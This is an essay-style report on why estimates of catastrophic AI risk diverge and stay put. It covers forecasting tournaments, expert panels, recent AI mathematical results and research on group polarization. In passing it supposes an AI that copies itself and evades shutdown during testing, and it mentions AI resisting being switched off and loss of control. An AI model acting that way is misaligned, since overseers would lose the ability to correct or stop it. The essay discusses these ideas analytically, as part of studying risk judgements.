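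The same reader thought that failing to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records was an extremely strong sign that the argument was not good enough. That would be fair if the organisers had picked superforecasters at random. But they picked people who had already rejected the argument and were likely to keep rejecting it whether it was good or bad, so their continued rejection is only weak evidence against it. The original tournament is better evidence because it did not select superforecasters for their scepticism, but its participants spent much less time on AI.

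*Why They Disagree*, which analysed arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, gives some independent support for the idea that the dispute is about how the world works. It found that proponents and critics of AI differ mainly in their causal models and forecasts, and much less in their moral views. But it covers only the reasons people state in public, which may not be the ones that formed their opinions. Rosenberg and colleagues say personality may matter too. The sceptics met deadlines more often and spent longer on each question, and some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants were more open to new experience.

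### Loyalty, trust and conformity

Eight weeks of regular contact with opponents barely changed anyone's estimates, which is evidence against one simple version of social convergence, in which people drift towards the views of the people they talk to. But the pressure to conform was weak. Every participant had ten allies, and Asch found that even one ally made people far less likely to go along with a wrong majority. Nor did anyone's job, friendships or reputation depend on pleasing the other camp, as they can depend on pleasing colleagues for people who move to a new city to work on AI safety.

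The project offers little evidence about conformity within each camp, where social pressure would be strongest. For each group, the most informative event due by 2030 was a change of mind among people like themselves. Sceptics would learn most from the superforecasters' median reaching 5%, and concerned participants from prominent alignment researchers halving their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who considered the researchers' change of mind would not have changed their own estimates at all. One explained, "if they don't convince me now, I am not sure I should be updating".

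Rosenberg and colleagues think the debate changed little mostly because participants treated their peers' opinions as evidence and deferred to them. But loyalty to those peers would produce the same answers. The researchers leave separating the two explanations to future work, which could start by comparing public and private answers.

Some of the answers suggest that members of a camp were thinking for themselves, because they disagreed more than people repeating shared views would. The concerned participants' initial estimates ranged from 4% to 65%. They also disagreed about what particular events would mean. If testers found an AI that could copy itself and evade shutdown, five of them would raise their estimates by between 5 and 20 points, but one would go from 60% to 3%, reasoning that only a well-aligned system would reveal such abilities to its testers. Six thought explosive economic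 growth would be a sign of lower risk, and five thought the opposite.

However, if members of a group hold similar conclusions for conflicting reasons, they may have reached the conclusions first and found the reasons later. This could also be true of the sceptics, who were just as divided over economic growth. Testing it would require asking people for their estimates and reasons when they first encounter the subject, which neither project could do.

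The design may even have strengthened people's loyalties. It put participants into two groups defined by their conclusions, and some of them wrote about the "risk-concerned team" and the "risk-skeptic team". A sceptic who moved to 10% would also have been leaving their group. The reader who thought the argument had failed also argued that the incentives were lopsided, because AI safety researchers would be among the most important people in history if they were right about the danger, while superforecasters would lose little by going up to 2% or 3%. But superforecasters have a reputation for cool judgement, and falling for a false prediction of catastrophe could damage it.

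The stalemate can be explained without any of these factors. People who start with very different estimates can update correctly on the same evidence under Bayes' rule and still disagree widely, and these participants mostly exchanged arguments that both sides could have read beforehand.

### What is a superforecaster's estimate for 2100 worth?

Superforecasters earned their title on questions unlike those about long-term AI risk. In one project that compared them with other forecasters, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Most research on this kind of forecasting covers geopolitical events up to two years ahead. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study in which experts outperformed simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some types of question, though the experts were much less accurate than over short periods. Rosenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anyone can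 forecast technology well over many decades.

Before the tournament began, three of the researchers involved in this work, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term substitutes for the long-run outcome are hard to find. Philip Tetlock, whose research is the origin of the term "superforecaster", originally held that long-term forecasts of this kind are very unreliable, and one of the sceptics in the 2023 project cited that view.

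Forecasts of very small probabilities are hard to check, even on questions that resolve quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.38% to each of thirty unrelated events whose true probability is 3%. There is a 40% chance that none of them happens, in which case the forecaster will appear to have been right. Telling the two probabilities apart with any confidence would take a hundred or more such events, and there are no past human extinctions to test forecasters on. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record and still be wrong by a factor of eight about the rarest events.

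Superforecasters may still have useful general habits, such as checking how often similar things have happened and resisting a vivid story. These habits help most when the future resembles the past, and the two camps disagree about whether it will. The specialists' 3% has no better track record behind it than the superforecasters' estimate, so the lack of a track record is not a reason to prefer the specialists' figure. When the institute later scored the tournament's short-term questions, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reported that the two groups had done about equally well overall, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between a person's accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

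Some sceptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One said that for their side "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since both were far too high.

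## Do estimates move when AI itself supplies new evidence?

Estimates of how fast AI will advance have changed a lot since 2022, and superforecasters' estimates have lately moved further than experts'. Estimates of the risk of catastrophe seem to have changed much less, although researchers have tracked them less closely. Neither the alignment community nor its critics control what new AI systems can do, so people in both camps should respond to AI progress if their beliefs follow evidence.

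### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the short-term questions from its tournament. AI did better than either group had expected on all four benchmarks below, which are listed with the probability each group had given to the actual result.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
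| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. For someone undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress, the result therefore favours the experts' view with a likelihood ratio of 3.7. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that is far too high, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them.

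On the climate questions, by contrast, progress was slower than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and domain experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the two groups had forecast 0.32 million and 0.60 million respectively. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields. They were more accurate on AI, where change was fast, but less accurate on climate, where it was slow, so their better record on AI may partly reflect a general expectation of change.

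Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk, so neither camp can claim that the better forecasters agree with it. But many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so this is a test of general forecasting skill and doesn't show whether the people who foresaw AI's progress also judge its dangers better.

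### Earlier dates, the same risk

AI researchers forecast much earlier dates for advanced AI in the 2023 edition of Grace's survey than in the 2022 edition, though the questions were mostly identical. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the fourteen months between the two. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same odds for 2047. The date for machines being able to take over every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The median estimate for extinction stayed near 5%.

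The 2023 survey drew respondents from six publication venues instead of two, so a change in respondents may explain part of the shift. The forecast dates are also imprecise, since the answers to two questions about nearly the same achievement were 69 years apart. However, both forecasts moved in the same direction just after a burst of visible progress, as one would expect if researchers were paying attention to it.

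A researcher can consistently bring the dates forward without changing their estimate of the risk. Most versions of the survey's questions about catastrophe either set no deadline or assumed that such machines would arrive. An earlier arrival changes those answers only if it makes the outcome worse, for example by leaving less time to work out how to control the machines. Even with a deadline of a hundred years, the effect is small. If a researcher puts the chance of such machines within the century at 70% and the total risk at 5%, the implied risk if they arrive is about 7%. Raising the 70% to 80% then raises the total only to 5.7%, which most people would still report as 5%.

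The steady median is also some evidence against social contagion among researchers in general. During those fourteen months, famous scientists publicly warned that AI could cause extinction. If researchers mostly took their estimates from prominent colleagues, the median should have risen. Another possibility is that people answer 5% when they think something is unlikely but serious, so neither evidence nor colleagues would easily change their answer.

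### The same panel nine months later

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, can track changes in estimates better because it surveys the same people repeatedly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. It also includes about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public. Its experts are a broader group than the alignment community, with many economists and think-tank staff.

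In mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026, the panel judged how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these averages for people who answered both times:

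| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled. Nine months of events brought experts and superforecasters closer on AI's impact, whereas months of debate in 2022 and 2023 had done little to reduce their disagreement about catastrophe. On one measure, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts. Their median forecast for when AI will complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

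Individual forecasts moved more than the averages suggest. Of the people who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. The institute publishes LEAP's results, so a superforecaster who moved towards the experts may have been responding to AI's progress or to the experts' forecasts. The public saw much of the same news and barely moved, perhaps because most people follow AI less closely.

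Although the superforecasters expected a larger impact from AI, almost 70% of them thought it would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. If an alarmed community were pulling everyone towards its views, one would expect the superforecasters, who moved most, to sound more alarmed than this.

The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as very good professionals. This is a forecast of the panel's future opinion, which may differ from the expert's own view of the technology, so the two should not be confused. A critic known as titotal found a similar mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's description of another LEAP question. The institute then revised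 the report, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts how likely AI is to cause a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median for a similar disaster by 2100 was 12%. The two panels contained different kinds of expert, so we can't conclude that experts have become less worried.

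Superforecasters were sceptical that AI would cause extinction, but they gave smaller disasters a higher probability than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 70% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

### A famous problem falls early

LEAP had also asked about one of the most striking events of 2026 before it happened. In August and September 2025, its panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The experts' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

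Some panelists with high forecasts relied on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said his company was close to solving one of the problems. Some with low forecasts thought that AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for a conceptual breakthrough. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious on these problems.

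In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid.

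LEAP's question has still not resolved, because it depends on the Clay Institute. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland points out that the institute recognises a solution only two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept it. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, but only 2% for 2027, mainly because of that rule. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute wants mathematicians to understand the proof, in addition to having computers check it. Anyone who gave a low probability for 2027 will therefore probably get a good score, including people who thought that AI could not do such mathematics. LEAP's scores will not distinguish those people from forecasters like Mayland who had read the rules, though their written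 reasons could.

Other forecasts had no such complication. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd (2026) cites this figure in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, a review of his own and other people's forecasts. Ben Todd, of 80,000 Hours, belongs to the community whose judgement is at issue. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, that AI experts did better, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

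Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* gave a dated scenario of very rapid progress, and a follow-up by the same writers, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that reality has gone about 70–90% as fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters as a group overshot on one benchmark, though by too little, in the writer's view, to learn much from. Epoch AI also found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make higher benchmark forecasts, which makes benchmark results a fair test of their views about timing. This correlation was not guaranteed, since someone could expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is far off.

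Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. Many people make public predictions, so after any surprise it is easy to find someone who predicted it. A forecaster's whole record is therefore better evidence than one success.

### Why capabilities are only part of the case

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sees the proof as a warning. He says that for decades beforehand, people had named proving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can reliably test, including improving AI. He compares the result to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a process that could go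 further.

Naming a sign in advance is good practice because nobody can then choose it to fit the outcome. The proof is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about testable skills, but extinction requires more than skill. Nobody can check an AI's aims the way a computer can check a proof line by line. The proof does little to settle how dangerous that is. Worried people can argue that abilities will therefore improve faster than control, while sceptics can answer that proving a theorem requires no wish to gather resources or resist being switched off.

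In 2023, both camps already gave AI about a 90% chance of beating humans in most economically relevant domains by 2100. If catastrophe requires such AI, and progress made its arrival certain without changing anything else, the concerned camp's estimate of catastrophe would rise from 20% to about 22%, and the sceptics' from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Faster progress could still matter by leaving less time to prepare. LEAP's experts gave a median of 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. By their own estimates, even extremely rapid progress should roughly double the probability, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.1. A sceptic at 0.1% who accepted the same ratio would reach 0.2%.

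The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting such forecasts from AI models. In September 2026 the median of four leading models was 12.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. When each model assumed that AI would improve faster over the next six months than it had predicted, its estimate for 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, from a median of 0.47%. The models have no colleagues or careers to protect, and in July 2026 one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. But their forecasts aren't an independent check on the alignment community's views, because their training data includes a great deal of that community's writing.

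### The cruxes of 2023

Most of the cruxes the two camps chose in 2023 can still occur before the deadline at the end of the decade. One was that the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction risk would reach 5%. LEAP's superforecasters have raised their expectations of AI's impact, but this does not meet that condition because a larger impact is not the same as a higher risk of extinction.

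Some new evidence concerns how governments respond to AI, which was one of the camps' main disagreements. In LEAP's 2026 survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count toward the forecast because the models had already been released, but it was a quick intervention. Official attention to AI had already reassured three concerned participants in 2023. Panelists disagreed about how much such responses would help. Some thought that smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

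LEAP does not show how the 22 participants from 2023 have changed their estimates, but their answers about how far each event would move them are unusually useful for studying this. Comparing those answers with what the participants actually do would help show whether they follow the evidence or keep to their group's view. A participant could have good reasons for departing from what they predicted, such as an event that nobody had asked about.

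### People who changed their minds

By his own account, Todd, who is part of the movement, changed how he made forecasts in response to results. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise, treating a jump from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12% rather than one from 10% to 20%. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, he forecast more accurately. Most of his errors had been too cautious, which would be surprising if the people around him had pushed him to exaggerate. But these forecasts were about capabilities and revenue, where results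 arrive within months, and he had no such feedback on the risk of catastrophe.

A more alarming change came from Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he "now sees" a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. This claim is largely about timing. Someone who already thought such a loss fairly likely at some point could come to expect it sooner without raising their overall estimate, much as the surveyed researchers moved their dates earlier.

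Six days after Chivers's article, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes result the week before, so Americans were hearing about a surprising achievement and experts' fears at the same time, and the poll cannot show which influenced them. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favour that policy with a p(doom) of 2% or of 50%.

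People who become less worried are harder to find in the news because their change of mind is less newsworthy. One example is the concerned participant who went from 60% to 30% in 2023. The reason was how governments and the public had reacted, not that AI had turned out weaker than expected.

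## Why do groups of like-minded people drift towards stronger views?

When people who already lean one way discuss a subject together, they usually end up leaning further that way. Psychologists call this group polarization and have two main explanations for it. Members may hear new arguments that mostly support their own side, or they may adjust their views after comparing themselves with one another. Researchers have spent decades testing these explanations against each other. The two correspond closely to the explanations for the alignment community's high estimates.

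The name "polarization" is confusing. *Knowledge through social networks* points out that people also use it for opinions within a group moving apart, whereas a group that polarizes in the psychologists' sense often becomes more united.

### From risky groups to polarized ones

In 1961 James Stoner, a graduate student at MIT, tested the common belief that groups are more cautious than individuals. He asked participants to advise imaginary people facing a risky choice. In a typical dilemma of this kind, which the psychologist David Myers wrote for his own research, Helen makes a comfortable living writing pulp westerns and has an idea for a serious novel. If it fails, she will have wasted a lot of time and energy. Participants mark the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 10 in 10, at which they would advise her to write it.

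Each participant answers about a dozen of these questions alone. Groups of about five then discuss every dilemma until they agree, and the researchers compare the group's answer with the average of its members' earlier answers. A group whose members started at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in 10 might well settle on 3, which is riskier than the average of 4 that simple compromise would produce. People also gave riskier answers on their own after a discussion, so they had not merely given way to the group.

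Researchers at first thought that groups like risk, but then they found dilemmas where discussion made groups more cautious. In one, Roger, a young father with a secure but badly paid job, considers selling his life insurance to buy shares in a little-known company. Most people already favour caution for Roger and boldness in some other dilemmas, and discussion strengthens both preferences. Discussion also strengthens attitudes that have nothing to do with risk. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found in 1969 that it made French students more positive about their president, whom they already liked, and more negative about Americans, whom they already disliked.

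For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, while opinions within each group grew more alike. Participants gave their opinions anonymously before and after the discussion, so they had little reason to say what the group wanted to hear. Some may still have sincerely changed their minds to fit in.

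### Arguments or comparison?

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that groups polarize because their members hear new arguments from each other. In their persuasive arguments theory, each member knows only some of the arguments that the group knows collectively. If most of the group's arguments favour one side, most of those that are new to a member will favour that side too, so everyone moves further in the direction they already leaned. The movement should stop once everyone has heard all the arguments.

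Social comparison theory instead attributes the drift to how people want to see themselves. Most people like to think they have a little more than average of whatever their group admires. Someone might advise Helen to write her novel if it has a 4 in 10 chance of success, guess that most people would want 5 or 6, and feel fairly bold. When they learn that several others said 3, they lower their own number to keep up. For the same reason, someone whose estimate of AI risk is 20% might go up to 30% in a group that admires people for facing the danger squarely, while someone at 1% might go down to 0.1% in a group that admires level-headedness.

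People who give an argument in conversation usually reveal their position as well, so experimenters had to separate the two. Some let participants hear arguments without learning what the speakers had concluded, and opinions still shifted. Others showed only the positions, and participants again moved further in the direction they already leaned, but usually by less than after a lively discussion.

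Comparison may still involve arguments even when nobody states any, because someone who learns that others disagree may start thinking up reasons why. Burnstein and Vinokur tested this in *What a Person Thinks upon Learning He Has Chosen Differently from Others* (1975). They showed participants other people's choices, then had some write down arguments for those choices and others write about a different dilemma. Only those who'd had a chance to think about the choices shifted their own. If the same happens with AI risk, someone who hears that a respected colleague is at 50% may think of reasons for such a high number, find them convincing, and later remember being persuaded by those reasons.

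Groups split evenly between two views are a cleaner test, because the two theories predict opposite results. If people compare themselves with others on their own side, two opposed camps in the same room should move apart. If they respond to arguments, the camps should move closer, since each hears points it had not considered. Vinokur and Burnstein ran two such experiments with 455 students for *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. The camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also occurred, but was small by comparison.

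By that standard, it is surprising that the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate barely moved. Persuasive arguments theory would explain this by the fact that the participants had already heard most of their opponents' case, whereas students who have just met a dilemma have many new arguments to share. The camps did not move apart either, which is some evidence against a strong effect of social comparison.

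Daniel Isenberg's meta-analysis *Group Polarization* (1986) combined 33 results from 21 articles. The average correlation was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison, where 0 means no effect on people's opinions. Isenberg concluded that both processes are real and work together, and that arguments tend to have the larger effect. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur had defended the stronger view that arguments alone are an adequate explanation. Their critics, Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, thought that comparison motivates the shifts and arguments make them easier.

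Isenberg's averages don't measure how much each process contributes to the drift in a real community. Most participants in such experiments had little reason to care what the others thought of them an hour later, so 0.44 probably understates the effect of comparison among friends and colleagues. But arguments seem to matter more for questions of fact, such as whether a defendant is guilty, and comparison more for questions of value, such as how long the sentence should be. Whether AI will kill everyone is a question of fact, though a person's answer may also affect what others think of them.

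Westwood (2015), in *The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change*, found similar evidence outside the laboratory. The study recorded who said what to whom in small groups at a nationally representative event, and how good each argument was. Well-justified arguments exchanged directly between participants consistently predicted changes of opinion. Nobody assigned the arguments at random, though, so people who were already wavering may have attracted better ones.

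### How a one-sided pool misleads careful people

A group can weigh every argument correctly and still go wrong, so the drift can lead to error even if most of it comes from people responding reasonably to arguments.

Suppose there are twenty independent arguments about AI risk. Ten make catastrophe more likely, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and ten count against it equally strongly. Someone who starts with a 5% estimate of catastrophe and hears all twenty will end at 5%. A worried community knows eight of the arguments for catastrophe and two of those against, while a sceptical community knows two for and eight against. At first, each member knows half of their own community's arguments, in the same proportions. The members of each community then talk among themselves until everyone knows all ten.

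| | Worried community | Sceptical community |
|---|---|---|
| Before talking | 15% | 1.5% |
| After talking | 37% | 0.5% |

The members of both communities mistakenly treat the arguments they have heard as a fair sample of the arguments that exist. None of them has misjudged an argument, deferred to anyone or tried to fit in. Someone in the worried community who knew how lopsided its pool of arguments was should arrive at an estimate well below 37%.

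The drift should slow as members run out of new arguments to share. But a research community keeps producing more, mostly on one side if Sempere is right, so the drift could continue for as long as the research does.

Exchanging arguments can also push two communities' opinions towards opposite poles, even if nobody is trying to differ from people they dislike. Mäs and Flache (2013) found this effect in group discussions with 96 people, reported in *Differentiation without Distancing*. Under their theory, it is enough that people talk mainly to others who resemble them.

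Some of the drift may happen without any new arguments. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each member of a group talked about an issue and how often they heard the others talk about it. People who expressed their opinion repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments and used them as their own. Repeating an argument should not give it more weight. People who explain the case for AI risk for a living, and prominent sceptics who often repeat the same rebuttal, are presumably more exposed to this effect than people who only read about the subject.

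People don't easily notice that a discussion has made them more extreme. Jessica Keating and colleagues had small like-minded groups discuss whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. Participants underestimated how far their opinions had shifted, because they misremembered what they had thought beforehand. People's accounts of how they came to worry about AI, or stopped worrying about it, may therefore be unreliable.

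### Do people bend mixed evidence to fit their views?

Beliefs might also polarize without any discussion, if people accept evidence that suits them and dismiss the rest. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on this in 1979, in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They recruited 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against, and showed them two invented studies of whether it deters murder. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Each student read one result that supported deterrence and one that contradicted it, and the researchers varied which method produced which result.

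Students on both sides found the study supporting their own view more convincing and better conducted. After reading both studies, they reported believing their original view more strongly.

Judging evidence by what one already believes can be reasonable. Someone with good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder has some reason to suspect a study that finds the opposite, just as physicists suspect a measurement of something travelling faster than light. It is harder to defend becoming more certain after reading two studies that roughly cancel out.

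It is doubtful, however, that the students really became more certain. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked them to judge how much their own views had changed, which people do badly. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller, McHoskey and colleagues asked participants the same kind of question but also compared their answers from before and after the reading. Participants reported becoming more extreme, but the comparison showed little sign of it.

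Another weakness of the original experiment was that every student read both studies, so the results could not show how either one affected opinions. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, instead assigned information at random in three large survey experiments. They tested for backlash, in which evidence against a person's view strengthens it, and found none, even under conditions that should have encouraged it. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, drew on 20 survey experiments about political persuasion and found that people moved slightly in the direction of the information, that different kinds of people moved by similar amounts, and that the changes lasted.

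If people in opposite camps respond to the same information in much the same way, the gap between their estimates will remain, but that information won't widen it. A widening gap would then more likely come from the camps hearing different things, as in the example of the two communities.

People with strong opinions might still be an exception. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*, 2025) tested this in two studies with 6,181 Americans. The team included researchers with opposing theories about which political groups are most rigid. Participants rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100, read evidence supporting them, and rated them again. One statement was that the American economy performs better under Democratic presidents, and its counterpart was that state economies perform better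 under Republican governors.

Across topics and studies, 54% to 68% of participants moved towards the evidence and 11% to 25% moved away from it. In the larger study, which deliberately included many people from the political extremes, ratings rose an average of 14.7 points among liberals and 12.8 among conservatives. People whose politics were one standard deviation more extreme moved only about 1 to 1.5 points less.

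These results don't show that people weighed the evidence well. In the smaller study, the evidence was little more than a sentence attributing the claim to research at a named university, yet ratings rose by about 18 points among conservatives and 20 among liberals. In the larger study, participants read a more informative text that looked like a blog post, and their ratings moved less. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but much of the movement could have been deference to a university. Bowes and colleagues also counted a small movement as rigidity, although a small movement is the right response to weak evidence. Participants saw only evidence that supported each statement, so the studies did not repeat the 1979 test of mixed evidence.

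### Seeing other people's numbers

P(doom) figures often circulate without arguments, in surveys, interviews and lists of famous people's estimates. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues studied how seeing bare numbers affects people's estimates. They asked 144 students in Zurich about quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the other students' estimates or the average of those estimates, while others saw neither.

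Combining independent guesses is useful because some are too high and others too low, so many of the errors cancel out. When the students saw each other's answers, the range of estimates narrowed and they became more confident, but their collective estimate did not become more accurate. Confidence also rose at the Harvard talk, and Lorenz and colleagues' result shows that it can rise just because people find that others agree with them.

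Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more encouraging result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40, gave them similar estimation tasks and let them revise their answers twice. In decentralised groups, each person was connected to four others and saw only their answers. In centralised groups, one person was connected to everybody else, and the others saw only that person's answer.

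The average estimate of the decentralised groups became more accurate. In the centralised groups, the average moved towards the central person's estimate, so it improved only when that person pulled it towards the truth.

The decentralised groups improved because people with worse estimates tended to revise them more. Suppose three people guess 100, 150 and 200, an average of 150, when the true answer is 100. If the person at 100 doesn't move and the other two each move halfway towards the average of the other people's guesses, the group's average falls to 137.5. If the person at 200 is the one who doesn't move, it rises to 162.5. Seeing other people's estimates therefore helps only if the people who revise least are usually the most accurate.

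People who carefully estimate the number of sweets in a jar may well know that they have been careful. There is much less reason to expect this of people estimating AI risk, because nobody has had feedback on their estimates. Someone who refuses to move from 90% or from 0.01% may be stubborn for reasons unrelated to whether they are right.

### How closely does the alignment community match the experiments?

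An online community in which thousands of people read the same few writers partly resembles Becker, Brackbill and Centola's centralised groups. If those writers are all wrong in the same direction, their readers will be too, and averaging the readers' estimates won't remove the error. But forum readers also see each other's comments and can choose between prominent people who disagree, whereas participants in the centralised groups couldn't look for a second opinion.

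Cass Sunstein's *On a danger of deliberative democracy* says that groups are most likely to move towards an extreme when like-minded people meet regularly without sustained exposure to competing views, and that a strong shared identity strengthens the effect. Many members of the alignment community do meet regularly and think of themselves as effective altruists or rationalists. It is less clear whether they lack exposure to competing views, since their forums carry criticism such as Sempere's and most people outside the community give lower estimates of the risk. But reading an objection in order to answer it is not the same kind of exposure as hearing it from a friend over several years.

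We can't tell from the experiments how far such a community should have drifted. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (2017) points out that, on a strong reading, both standard theories imply that every group will shift towards the extreme once the theory's conditions are met, so neither can readily predict what a particular group will do. In the only earlier experiment on how the pattern of connections between members affects polarization, the groups hardly polarized.

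In Colorado, discussion made opinions within each group more alike. The concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project don't fit this laboratory pattern, because they disagreed widely from the start. However, the organisers chose only eleven people, who may have come from smaller circles that each agree among themselves.

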